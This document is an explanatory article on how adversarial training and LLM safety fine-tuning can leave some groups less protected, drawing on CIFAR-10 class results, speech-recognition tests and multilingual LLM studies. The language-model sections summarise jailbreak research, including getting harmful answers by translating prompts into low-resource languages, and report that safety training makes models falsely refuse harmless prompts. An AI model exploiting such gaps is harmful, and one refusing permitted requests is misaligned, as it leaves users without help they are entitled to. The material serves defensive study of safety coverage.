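# Why safety protections from adversarial training may cover some user groups worse than others

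## Adversarial training, safety fine-tuning and the kinds of group compared

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool by training it on inputs altered, usually by a program, to make it fail. The method was developed mainly for image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "cat" or "car". Safety fine-tuning has a related purpose for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. After pretraining, in which a model learns to produce text from a huge body of writing, developers train it further to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely.

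Developers usually summarize the results of either kind of training as one average over a test set. That average can improve even when one group gets little of the protection, or most of the wrong answers and needless refusals that the training causes. Researchers have found such gaps among image classes, groups of speakers and languages. They often describe these gaps in the same words, which makes the findings look more alike than they are.

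### The training loop and its three errors

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave adversarial training the form that much later work builds on. Before training, the developer fixes a set S of changes an attacker may make to an input. For images, S usually limits how much each pixel's value may change, for instance to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written epsilon.

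Each round then has two steps. An attacking program takes an image x with its correct label y and looks for the allowed change δ that makes the model's loss as large as possible (the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse). It works out which way to nudge each pixel, takes a small step that way, trims whatever exceeds the budget, and repeats. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss on the altered image, with the correct label still attached. In the next round the attacker faces the changed model. In symbols:

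min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the loss and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training, so people call this the min-max objective. It takes the worst case over changes to a single input, but a plain average over inputs. This matters for groups because the loss doesn't have to fall evenly across inputs, and almost all of the reduction can come from the easy pictures.

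Three error rates describe the result, and Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed how they fit together. Standard error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Robust error is the share that it gets wrong already or that an attacker can make it get wrong within the budget. Boundary error covers the inputs in between, which the classifier gets right until an attack flips them; they sit within epsilon of the boundary where its answer changes. No input counts towards both standard and boundary error, so:

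robust error = standard error + boundary error

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 150 of 1,000 unaltered images, and an attacker can make it misclassify another 400 by altering them. Its standard error is 15 per cent, its boundary error 40 per cent and its robust error 55 per cent.

Training can push standard error and robust error in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues give a toy case in which the inputs are points on a line, cut into strips of width epsilon whose labels alternate between positive and negative. A classifier that has learned the strips exactly has no standard error, but an attack can move any point into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100 per cent. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error stays at 50 per cent. The second classifier is useless, yet it has the lower robust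 error, which is the measure that adversarial training minimises. Its 50 per cent is also an average of no errors on the positive class and 100 per cent error on the negative class.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, calculated the same sum for each class separately. This distinguishes classes that the model misclassifies even without an attack from classes whose correct predictions an attacker can easily change. They used the term robust fairness for the wider issue of how evenly a model's accuracy and resistance to attack are spread across classes.

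### The counterparts in language models

Most safety fine-tuning has no attacker's step. The simplest refusal training gives the model prompts paired with answers and raises the probability of each answer, word by word. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reran a standard recipe with 20,000 ordinary instructions and their answers, plus 1,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a safe refusal. On two of the three models tested, the defence rate (the share of harmful or adversarial prompts answered safely) passed 90 per cent. But refusals of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process, also rose above 20 per cent. These false refusals rose together with the correct ones because the models process the two sorts of prompt in much the same way.

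Developers can also train on preferences, using pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second model to score answers and reward the language model for high scores. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate scoring model. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) tests DPO on Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

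OpenAI combines worked examples with reinforcement learning. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's older models learned either to comply or to refuse. For GPT-5, the company changed the reward to a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A plainly unsafe answer then scores zero, however helpful it is, and a partial, harmless answer can score higher than a flat refusal. A count of refusals therefore no longer measures how safe such a model is. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared training on examples, on written-out reasoning and on preferences across three open models. It found no method that spread refusals widely through the network, preserved general ability and also let small edits correct the refusals.

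Training on red-team prompts comes closer to the image case. Red teaming is the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Training on a fixed collection of jailbreaks covers only known attacks. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method, R2D2, that updates the attacks during training. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts, which a search program repeatedly revises against the current version of the model. After training, that program succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time against the R2D2 model and 31.8 per cent of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with conventional safety training. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike the one used in training, so protection may also be weaker for groups whose prompts differ from the training prompts.

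Some newer attackers also learn during training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports a 17 per cent gain in robustness over training against a static attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against an attacker model that improved alongside its opponents, mainly to help GPT-5.6 resist instructions planted in material it reads.

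*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) sets out a min-max objective for language models. Training searches for the jailbreak that makes a harmful answer most likely and teaches the model to answer it safely, with an added term to preserve ordinary usefulness. The search is the difficult part, because a program can't change a word by a small amount the way it can a pixel. The search program that Mazeika and colleagues used took 20 minutes to produce one attack prompt from scratch.

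Researchers have therefore moved the attack inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which can be changed by small amounts. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, trained models to keep refusing while an attacker altered the activations at several layers. On Llama 2, this method equalled or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with less than a seven-hundredth of the computation. This version has a true budget, meaning a numerical limit on how much the attacker can alter the activations. In the setup that *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes, the altering vector must be shorter than 6.0. But we don't know which sentences that limit covers, so a harmful request in dialect might fall inside it or far outside.

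A guard classifier is a separate model that screens prompts or answers for harmful content without changing the language model itself. Mazeika and colleagues call this kind of filtering the most widely used defence in production. The classifier has its own training data, so it can have its own gaps, both in the harmful content it lets through and in the harmless content it blocks.

Most safety fine-tuning, then, is not adversarial training in the strict sense. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of research on attacks against language models, describe two differences beyond the missing search. An image attacker has to stay close to the original picture, because replacing a cat with a dog would not show that the classifier had made an error. A jailbreak has no such limit, because a model should not produce harmful text in response to any input. "Harmful" also has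 no formal definition, so there is no exact loss to maximise. Without such a limit or an exact loss, the sum of standard and boundary error has no direct equivalent for a chatbot. A gap among image classes is therefore a reason to check language models for a similar gap, but only suggestive evidence that they have one.

### Who the groups are

"Group" has four different meanings in this literature. In most of the image work it means an output class, such as cat or car, rather than a set of users. Unequal protection of classes affects people only through how the classifier is used, for example when it recognizes some traffic signs far less reliably than others.

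Work on language models often groups users by language or dialect, which is convenient because the prompt itself shows which language it is in. But this grouping leaves unclear who is harmed when protections are weaker in one language. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) got harmful answers out of GPT-4 by machine-translating English prompts, so anyone with a translation program can exploit a weak refusal in Hausa. People who ask for help in Hausa face a different problem, which is that they may get a harmful or irrelevant answer.

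Other studies group users by identity. In *Measuring Equality in Machine Learning Security Defenses*, Richards, Raff and Matuszek (2023) compared how well defenses for speech recognisers protected speakers of different accents, ages and genders. They chose such groups because earlier work had used class labels as stand-ins for people. Identity is harder to determine with a chatbot. A user may state it, or the model may infer it, possibly wrongly, from a name or wording.

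The people whom harmful content targets may not be users. Yuan and colleagues tested OpenAI's models on prompts that include hate speech and attempts to find someone else's private data. For these prompts, the safeguard has to stop the user in order to protect someone outside the conversation. In the speech case, the user is the victim of the attack. "This group gets less protection" can therefore mean that the model fails the group's members when they use it, or that it helps other people harm them, and the same model could do well on one count and badly on the other.

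### Gaps that the training added

A difference between groups after protective training may have existed before the training. The added gap is the part that the training created, and measuring it requires comparing a model with the training to one without it. The invented figures below are defence rates for three groups of users, with 100 adversarial prompts per group.

| Group | Before safety training | After safety training | Change in points |
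|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | +30 |
| B | 55% | 85% | +30 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Average | 55% | 75% | +20 |

The average rises by 20 points, but group C gains nothing. A was 10 points ahead of C before the training and is 40 ahead after it, so the training added 30 points to the gap. The "after" column alone can't show this. If C had started at 20 per cent, the final rates would be the same, but the training would have helped A and C equally and added no gap between them. Weighting the average by traffic makes C's lack of improvement even harder to see. If A sends 80 per cent of the prompts, B 15 and C 5, the average rises from 59 to 87 per cent.

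In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model. The average attack success rate over ten languages fell from 21.7 to 17.1 per cent, but the rate for Swahili, which was not in the training data, stayed at about 95 per cent.

Adversarial training can add a gap between groups without making anyone worse off. Group C, for example, is exactly as exposed as it was before. In the image tests of Xu and colleagues, an attacker could make the model misclassify every picture in every class before adversarial training, and the training then protected some classes far more than others. It also raised standard error, the error rate on pictures nobody has attacked, much more for some classes than for others, and that is a loss. Unequal benefits and unequal losses call for different remedies, and a single gap figure combines them.

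The comparison also depends on how closely the two models match. Shen and colleagues measured how often Llama 2 answered harmfully, leaving out irrelevant replies. The base model did so for 77.4 per cent of prompts in languages with plenty of training text and 80.4 per cent in low-resource languages, which have little. For the chat version, the figures were 35.6 and 57.0 per cent, so the gap grew from 3 points to 21. But the chat version had been trained to follow instructions as well as to be safe, so the extra 18 points reflect the combined effect of both kinds of training. Yuan and colleagues used a tighter design, with two models that had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and differed only in the safety training method. Comparing them can show the effect of changing the method. Measuring the whole added gap from safety training would need a third model,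 built the same way but given no safety training.

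## Why adversarial training widens gaps between image classes

Most of the evidence on gaps between image classes comes from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs. It has ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles, with the same number of pictures in each, so differences in class size can't explain a gap between two classes.

### The class results on CIFAR-10

Xu and colleagues trained one network design both conventionally and adversarially, with a perturbation budget of 8 steps per pixel. Adversarial training raised the standard error on cats from 11.3 to 34.8 per cent, and on cars from 1.8 to 6.1 per cent. Robust error was 100 per cent for every class under conventional training, and adversarial training cut it by 65.7 points for cars but only 17.3 points for cats. The other classes fall in between, as the table shows (all figures are percentages).

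| Class | Standard error, conventional training | Standard error, adversarial training | Boundary error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 39.5 | 66.4 |
| Bird | 6.4 | 23.3 | 45.1 | 68.4 |
| Deer | 6.1 | 20.8 | 53.9 | 74.7 |
| Frog | 5.1 | 12.6 | 38.9 | 51.5 |
| Plane | 4.0 | 11.7 | 33.2 | 44.9 |
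| Horse | 5.2 | 9.8 | 37.2 | 47.0 |
| Truck | 4.3 | 9.5 | 32.8 | 42.3 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 34.4 | 40.8 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 28.2 | 34.3 |
| Average | 5.8 | 16.2 | 39.1 | 55.3 |

Adversarial training widened the gap in standard error between cats and cars by 19.2 points, from 9.5 to 28.7. The gap in robust error grew from zero to 48.4 points. Boundary error is higher for deer than for cats, partly because the network classifies fewer cats correctly, which leaves fewer for an attacker to flip. Among correctly classified images, an attacker can flip 73 per cent of cats, 68 per cent of deer and 30 per cent of cars.

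Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a larger network, with photographs of house numbers, and with a different way of limiting the attacker. They also saw it with randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the inputs and never trains on attacks. The smoothing result suggests that the gap comes more from trying to lower average robust error than from the particular training loop.

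Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found the gap independently in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. *GF-Score* (2026) credits Benz's team with documenting it first, while *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) credits Xu's. Benz and colleagues wrote down their questions and methods before running the main experiments, which makes it less likely that they picked out a striking result afterwards. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on the worst class was about 9 points below the average after conventional training and about 30 points below it after adversarial training.

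Benz and colleagues then varied almost everything except the images. For each trained network, they measured how far every class lay above or below the average, then compared these patterns using a similarity score where 1 means the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, different network designs scored above 0.93 against each other, and different training settings scored above 0.97. A quirk of one network would not explain why cats were also weak in the others, and the researchers concluded that the cause lies mainly in the data. The kind of disturbance also matters. Cats were the weakest class under attack, but dogs were the weakest under most natural disturbances, such as frost.

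Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, extended the comparison to six datasets. The largest gap in robust accuracy between classes was 6 points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that networks classify easily, and 40 to 50 points on most of the others. It was 80 points among twelve classes sampled from ImageNet, a large, varied photograph collection. On CIFAR-10, they tested four versions of adversarial training against five attacks, and cars were the most robust class and cats the most vulnerable in all twenty combinations.

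Tian and colleagues report that the variance in accuracy between classes on CIFAR-10 was 28 times as large with adversarial training as with standard training. They seem to have compared the standard network's accuracy on unaltered images with the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack. The sizes of the gaps fit that comparison, and the standard network's robust accuracy can hardly be the baseline because it is close to zero in every class. If that is the comparison, the ratio mixes the effect of the training with the effect of a harder test.

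### How a spread-out class loses ground

To isolate one possible cause in the data, Xu and colleagues analysed artificial data with two classes of equal size. Each class follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, and one has a standard deviation K times the other's, with K greater than 1. The classifier is linear, which in one dimension means a single cut-off that assigns points on its left to one class and points on its right to the other.

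They proved that the cut-off with the lowest average standard error makes more mistakes on the spread-out class than on the compact one. They also proved that the cut-off with the lowest average robust error lies nearer to the spread-out class, so its standard error is higher on that class and lower on the compact class than the first cut-off's.

The proof uses the fact that an attacker does most damage by pushing each point a distance ε towards the other class. If the centres of the two classes are at −c and c, minimising robust error is therefore equivalent to minimising standard error with the centres at −(c − ε) and c − ε. Adversarial training places the boundary as if the classes were closer together than they are. When classes of unequal spread move closer together, the best boundary shifts towards the more spread-out class.

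A small example makes the shift concrete. Put the compact class at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, put the spread-out class at 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and let epsilon be 0.5. The best cut-off t lies between the centres, at the point where the two bell curves are equally high, which gives

3t² + 10ct + 3c² = 8 ln 2

With c = 2, the solution is t = −0.34. The attack reduces c to 1.5, which changes the solution to t = −0.08. The table compares these two cut-offs with two others that a developer might choose for fairness (errors are again in per cent).

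| Cut-off | What it achieves | Standard error, compact class | Standard error, spread-out class | Robust error, compact class | Robust error, spread-out class | Average robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | Lowest average robust error | 2.8 | 14.9 | 7.8 | 21.5 | 14.6 |
| −0.34 | Lowest average standard error | 4.8 | 12.1 | 12.3 | 17.9 | 15.1 |
| −0.50 | Equal robust errors | 6.7 | 10.6 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
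| −0.67 | Equal standard errors | 9.1 | 9.1 | 20.2 | 13.9 | 17.1 |

Moving from the conventional cut-off at −0.34 to the robust one at −0.08 lowers average robust error from 15.1 to 14.6 per cent, but raises the robust error of the spread-out class from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. The training achieves its objective of reducing average robust error, yet leaves that class with more mistakes on unaltered inputs and less protection against attacks.

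This happens because an attack of a given size does more damage to the compact class. A push of 0.5 is half a standard deviation for the compact class but only a quarter of one for the spread-out class. When the cut-off is at −0.34 and the data is under attack, moving the cut-off slightly to the right corrects about three compact-class points for every two spread-out points it misclassifies. Training therefore moves the cut-off to the right, because doing so improves average accuracy.

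*Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) uses the same pair of bell curves to study how fairness affects robustness, and concludes that fair training and robust training move the boundary in opposite directions. The table supports this if fairness means equal standard errors, since the cut-off then has to move left to −0.67 and average robust error rises to 17.1 per cent. But the size of the increase depends on which errors the developer wants to equalise. A cut-off at −0.50 gives both classes the same robust error, with an average little more than a percentage point above its minimum. In this example, the usual objective lowers average robust error by that one point but leaves a gap of almost 14 points between the classes.

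In this example, adversarial training lowers the standard error of the compact class, whereas on CIFAR-10 it raised standard error in every class. Xu and colleagues therefore added a second kind of feature to their model. Alongside a few strong features that separate the classes by more than an attacker can undo, the model now has many weak ones that each separate them only slightly. A conventional classifier uses all of these features, but a robust one has to ignore the weak ones because an attacker can reverse them. Both classes lose accuracy as a result, and according to the theorem, the spread-out class loses more.

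One step in the printed proof of this last theorem is loose, because it compares the inputs to the normal distribution function when the claim is about the outputs, which are the error rates. The step is sound when the compact class's error rises and both error rates stay below 50 per cent, which covers the cases of practical interest. A larger limitation is that all of these results concern linear classifiers on Gaussian data, with a budget smaller than half the distance between the centres. They prove that a gap can grow between classes of equal size, but not that classifiers do badly on cats because pictures of cats vary more than pictures of cars.

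### Classes that resemble each other

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, doubted that the variety of cat pictures explains cats' low robust accuracy. They trained two robust classifiers on five CIFAR-10 classes each, using the same cat pictures in both. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes when the other four were animals, and the highest when the other four were not. Because only the other classes changed, the variety of the cat pictures can't explain the difference in rank.

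Lee and colleagues started from the two Gaussian classes of equal size and unequal spread. They proved that as the centres move apart, the error of the spread-out class falls and the gap in error between the classes narrows, both with and without an attacker. In their formulas, the attack appears only as a subtraction of epsilon from half the distance between the centres, so it has the same effect as bringing the classes closer together. This is the same mechanism that shifts the cut-off. In the worked example, moving the centres from ±2 to ±4 would shrink the gap in robust error from almost 14 points to 0.7.

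These proofs still depend on unequal spread. If two classes have the same size and spread, they are mirror images of each other, so neither can do worse than the other, however close they are. With three classes, position alone can make one do worse than the others. Suppose three bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, have centres at −3, 0 and 3. The best cut-offs are at −1.5 and 1.5. Without an attack, the error rate is 6.7 per cent for each outer class and 13.4 per cent for the middle class, which has a neighbour on each side. An attack that can shift each point by up to 0.5 raises these rates to 15.9 and 31.7 per cent.

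But the best cut-offs in this three-class case are the same with and without an attacker, so a conventionally trained classifier would make exactly the same errors, and adversarial training adds nothing to the gap. Closeness between classes can explain which class is weak, but not why adversarial training makes it weaker. Another cause may be the loss of small features that had helped to tell similar classes apart. A cat and a dog may differ mostly in fine detail that an attacker can alter, while a cat and a truck differ in ways that survive any change within the attacker's budget. This account is plausible, but none of the theorems fully covers it.

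Experiments on photographs give considerable support to the idea that a class is harder to classify robustly when it is close to other classes. Lee and colleagues paired birds with deer, horses and trucks in turn. The further the other class was from birds, the better the classifier did on birds and the smaller the gap between the two classes. Across all ten classes, robust accuracy rose with a class's average distance from the others and showed no clear relation to the variance within the class. This contradicts the simplest reading of the theorem by Xu and colleagues, that higher variance makes a class harder. But the distances come from the trained robust network itself, which weakens the comparison. A network that confuses cats with dogs will tend to place them close together, so the short distance may partly result from the low accuracy it is supposed to explain.

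Tian and colleagues came closer to a direct test of the cause. An attack made their robust classifier label 200 of the cat test images as dogs. When they removed the dog class from the training data and retrained the network, 119 of those 200 images resisted attack. The other 81 were misclassified as something else, so similarity to dogs accounts for much of these images' weakness but not all of it.

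A class may look fragile partly because of the backgrounds in its pictures. Tian and colleagues noticed that the cat pictures that best resisted attack tended to have plain white backgrounds. When they replaced the backgrounds of all 1,000 test pictures of cats with white, robust accuracy on cats rose from 26.2 to 40.3 per cent with no change to the network. Accuracy without an attack rose only from 71.0 to 74.2 per cent.

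*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) argues that the classes people use are unevenly spaced, which makes some harder to protect than others, and that standard adversarial training minimises one average loss as though the spacing were even.

### Unequal class sizes and heavy tails

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) find in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* that adversarial robustness widens the gap in standard accuracy only when one class is more common than the other. This seems at first to conflict with the results above, but the difference comes from their assumptions. They give both Gaussian classes the same covariance, so their spreads match in every direction, and let the majority class be R times as common as the minority.

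Robustness then has two effects. It makes the classifier ignore features that an attacker can reverse, which generally lowers accuracy on both classes by the same amount. It also strengthens the pull of the larger class. Any classifier that minimises average error leans towards the majority when the evidence is unclear, and removing features makes the evidence unclear more often. In their main example, m strong features separate the classes, each with its class average at a distance η from zero. The standard error of the minority class under the robust classifier is

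Φ( log R / (2√m (η − ε)) − √m η )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The formula for the majority class has a minus sign before the first term. The two classes have equal errors when R is 1, because log R is then zero. If R is larger, the first term grows as the budget ε approaches η, and the gap between the errors widens.

Hu and colleagues give an example with four strong features of size 1, 48 weak ones of size 0.5, a perturbation budget of 0.75 and a majority class about 7.4 times as common as the minority. The conventional classifier gets less than 0.1 per cent of either class wrong. The robust classifier is still almost perfect on the majority class but gets half of the minority class wrong. With classes of equal size, the same formula gives an error of 2.3 per cent for both. About 2 percentage points of the minority's error therefore come from giving up the weak features,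 and the other 48 come from the imbalance.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, had already shown for Gaussian classes that the conflict between standard and robust accuracy grows when the data are imbalanced. To test how much depends on the data being Gaussian, Hu and colleagues used Cauchy distributions instead, whose heavy tails make values far from the centre much more common. When the majority class was large enough, both the conventional and the robust classifier assigned every input to it, so the gap was already as wide as possible and robustness did not add to it. When the class centres were far enough apart, robustness narrowed the gap by lowering accuracy on the majority class and raising it on the minority.

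Hu and colleagues also trained classifiers on pairs of real classes, with the majority up to ten times as common as the minority. On MNIST, the gap in standard accuracy that adversarial training added grew with the imbalance, as the Gaussian theory predicts. On CIFAR-10, with cats and dogs, the added gap shrank almost to zero at ratios of 5 and 10, because the conventional classifier already misclassified nearly all of the minority class. They suggest that CIFAR-10 pictures have heavier tails than MNIST digits. They measured both sets and found CIFAR-10 more scattered, but their suggestion remains a conjecture. Even so, a small added gap can be a bad sign if the minority class's accuracy was already too low to fall much further.

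Xu and colleagues prove that a gap can arise between classes of equal size if their spread differs, and Hu and colleagues prove that it can also arise from unequal sizes when the spread is equal. The CIFAR-10 results show that imbalance isn't necessary in practice either, since every class there has the same number of pictures. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the added gap was close to zero for every balanced pair except cats and dogs, an exception they attribute to cats being harder to learn. Outside such benchmarks, classes usually differ in both size and difficulty, and Hu and colleagues leave the combined effect to future work.

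### The strength of the attack

If an attack works like moving classes closer together, then training against a stronger attack should widen the accuracy gap between them further. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, tested this by training networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16 steps per pixel, then attacking them all with a budget of 16. For one network design under a quick, single-step attack, the larger training budget raised average robust accuracy from 28.9 to 41.3 per cent. Robust accuracy on ships rose from 34.2 to 62.4 per cent, but it fell from 12.0 to 7.8 per cent on cats and from 17.5 to 13.7 per cent on deer.

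This outcome is worse for cats than the one in the first experiment, where adversarial training gave cats less protection than cars but more than they had before. In this experiment, raising the training budget took away some of the little protection cats had. A developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the largest budget.

Ma and colleagues also report that the variance of robust accuracy between classes rose with the training budget for every network and attack they tested. This is weaker evidence than the figures for single classes, because the variance has to be small when accuracy is close to zero in every class. Under a stronger, many-step attack, the same network design had an average robust accuracy of only 3.3 per cent at the smallest training budget and 23.9 per cent at the largest, which left much more room for classes to differ. The standard deviation between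 classes rose from about 2.6 to 12.4 points but fell relative to the average. The drop in accuracy on cats and deer doesn't have this problem, although it comes from an easier attack, and the paper gives no error bars.

The paper also proves, again for a linear classifier and two Gaussian classes, that the variance in robust accuracy between the classes increases with the training budget, as long as the test attack's budget is fixed and at least as large as the training budget. The proof includes the case in which both classes have the same spread, but the gap in that case is an example of the imbalance effect. If the classes were also the same size, they would be mirror images and there could be no gap. The formulas contain a constant that Ma and colleagues take to be positive, and when the spreads are equal, it can only reflect unequal class sizes.

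According to another theorem in the paper, when classes have equal spread, adversarial training always produces at least as much variance in robust accuracy as conventional training. Hu and colleagues say the proof is flawed because it jumps between two equations without explanation and its final inequality fails for small budgets. This objection doesn't affect the paper's experiments. Their own theorem gives a similar result for standard accuracy when the classes differ in size.

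The strength of the attack matters in testing as well as in training, because a weak test attack can make protection look more even across classes than it is. Tian and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained network with a single-step attack and then with a many-step attack. Robust accuracy fell from 81.2 to 71.6 per cent on cars and from 41.5 to 25.3 per cent on cats. They attribute the larger drop for cats to the number of cat images close to the decision boundary, where a better search for the right direction helps the attack succeed. They then designed an attack to exploit that closeness. Against the network with the least confident predictions, it lowered robust accuracy by a further 10.3 points on average and 24.9 points on deer.

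Strengthening adversarial training doesn't always hurt the weakest class; the effect depends on which setting the developer increases. TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, penalises predictions that change under attack, with a weight the developer sets. Xu and colleagues tested it at two weights while keeping the perturbation budget the same. At the higher weight, robust error fell from 57.7 to 49.3 per cent on average and from 84.7 to 77.6 per cent in the weakest class. However, error on unaltered pictures rose more in the weakest class, from 31.2 to 39.1 per cent, than on average, from 14.6 to 19.6 per cent.

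### Whether lower accuracy alone explains the gap

Conventionally trained networks already show small accuracy gaps between classes. Adversarial training lowers average accuracy on unaltered images, so the larger gaps seen after it might simply be the existing ones scaled up with the number of errors. Xu and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

Their theorem shows that, in principle, lower accuracy and a wider gap between classes need not occur together. In the worked example, average standard error rises only from 8.5 to 8.8 per cent, while the gap between the two classes grows from 7.3 to 12.1 percentage points. In the balanced case studied by Hu and colleagues, both classes lose accuracy but no gap opens between them.

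On CIFAR-10, a general rise in error and a wider gap between classes occur together, and the well-known comparison of cats with cars is poor evidence for separating them. Adversarial training raised average standard error (error on unaltered images) from 5.8 to 16.2 per cent, a factor of 2.8. If the error of every class had grown by that factor, the gap between cats and cars would have reached 26.7 points, close to the actual 28.7. Uniform scaling would therefore produce about 17 of the 19 added points. In relative terms cars did slightly worse than cats, since their error grew 3.4-fold and that of cats 3.1-fold. Someone who needs the classifier to recognise cats still gets 23 or 24 more mistakes per hundred cat pictures, but the comparison doesn't show that the training treats hard classes differently.

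Birds and horses are a better example because their standard error rates were close before adversarial training, at 6.4 and 5.2 per cent. If adversarial training had raised every class's error by the same factor, this 1.2-point gap would have grown to about 3 points. Instead, the errors rose to 23.3 and 9.8 per cent, a gap of 13.5 points. In the larger network that Xu and colleagues tested, the gap grew from 1.8 to 12.0 points. A developer therefore can't predict the size of the gap after adversarial training from the gap before it.

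The results from Ma and colleagues support the same conclusion. Robust accuracy fell for cats and deer while the average rose by more than 12 points, so a fall in the average can't explain their losses.

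## Tests on groups of people in speech, face and income data

The results for image classes are a reason to test groups of people, but they don't predict which group will lose, or by which measure, because a group can belong on both sides of a classifier's decision boundary. Every picture of a cat belongs on the cat side, so when the boundary between cats and dogs moves towards the cats, as in the two-Gaussian theorem, cats lose accuracy and dogs gain it. Women belong on both sides of a boundary between high and low incomes. If that boundary moves so that the model misses more high-earning women, the model also mistakes fewer low-earning women for high earners. Existing tests on groups of people have given differing results.

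### Familiar and unfamiliar voices

Richards and colleagues trained networks to recognise single spoken words, using two speech datasets whose speakers had reported their own age, gender and accent. AudioMNIST contains the digits 0 to 9 spoken by 60 people, mostly men in their twenties and people with German accents. Every speaker has recordings in both the training and test sets. Common Voice Clips contains 13 words, more than 15,000 training recordings and 14 English accents. Its test speakers may not appear in the training set, and some combinations of gender, age and accent appear only in its test set.

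For each collection they trained 40 models, covering two versions of one network, five strengths of adversarial training (including none) and four levels of random noise added to the training recordings. They attacked each model at six strengths and combined the results into one accuracy score per group. They measured the gap in protection as the largest difference between any two groups' scores, then calculated how strongly the use of each defence correlated with that gap.

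On AudioMNIST, the gaps between accents and between age groups were smaller with adversarial training. On Common Voice, the gaps for accent, age and gender were larger with adversarial training, especially for age, and a larger training budget was associated with a slightly larger gap. Richards and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may benefit every group only when the same voices appear in training and use. If so, it would suit a device trained for a few known users better than one used by strangers.

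This is weak evidence for that explanation. The two collections also differ in size, vocabulary and mix of accents, any of which could matter. Keeping some of the 60 AudioMNIST speakers out of training would have tested the explanation more directly. The correlations also rest on few models, 25 for AudioMNIST and 34 for Common Voice, after Richards and colleagues removed those that performed no better than chance. With 25 independent models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and these models are not independent, since they share their data and most of their design.

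Another problem with the AudioMNIST result is that a model can show no gap between groups simply by guessing. Each speaker recorded every digit equally often, so a model that always answers "seven" is right 10 per cent of the time for everyone. Richards and colleagues removed 15 models for guessing, but their published list implies that they kept four with accuracies between 10.1 and 12.9 per cent on unattacked recordings. All four were adversarially trained, so some of the apparent equality may come from models that performed poorly for everyone.

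On Common Voice, low scores distort the comparison in the opposite direction. The undefended network scored 0.0003 under attack, out of a possible 0.3, which leaves no room for a gap between groups. The best adversarially trained network scored 0.03. The wider gap after training may therefore reflect unequal gains under attack rather than losses. Training did reduce accuracy on unattacked recordings, from 87 per cent for the undefended network to 76 per cent for the trained one.

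### Genuine speakers rejected as attackers

Some defences reject inputs that look suspicious. Richards and colleagues give the example of a worker who directs a robot arm by voice and whose accent the system mistakes for an attack. A model without such a defence rejects nobody, so any gap between groups in false rejections comes entirely from the defence.

They tested two methods on recordings that nobody had attacked. Neural rejection fits a second classifier to the activations in the network's last layer, and rejects a recording if its activations aren't similar enough to those of any known word. Randomized smoothing makes many noisy copies of the recording, classifies each copy and counts the answers. It rejects the recording if the most common answer's lead over the runner-up isn't statistically significant.

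The table shows the results on Common Voice, averaged over a range of rejection thresholds. Each gap is the difference between the most and least rejected groups, so 0.273 means about 27 percentage points.

| | Neural rejection | Randomized smoothing, fewest copies (10) | Randomized smoothing, most copies (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average false rejection rate | 0.337 | 0.116 | 0.001 |
| Gap by gender | 0.014 | 0.069 | 0.002 |
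| Gap by age | 0.101 | 0.119 | 0.004 |
| Gap by accent | 0.273 | 0.178 | 0.003 |

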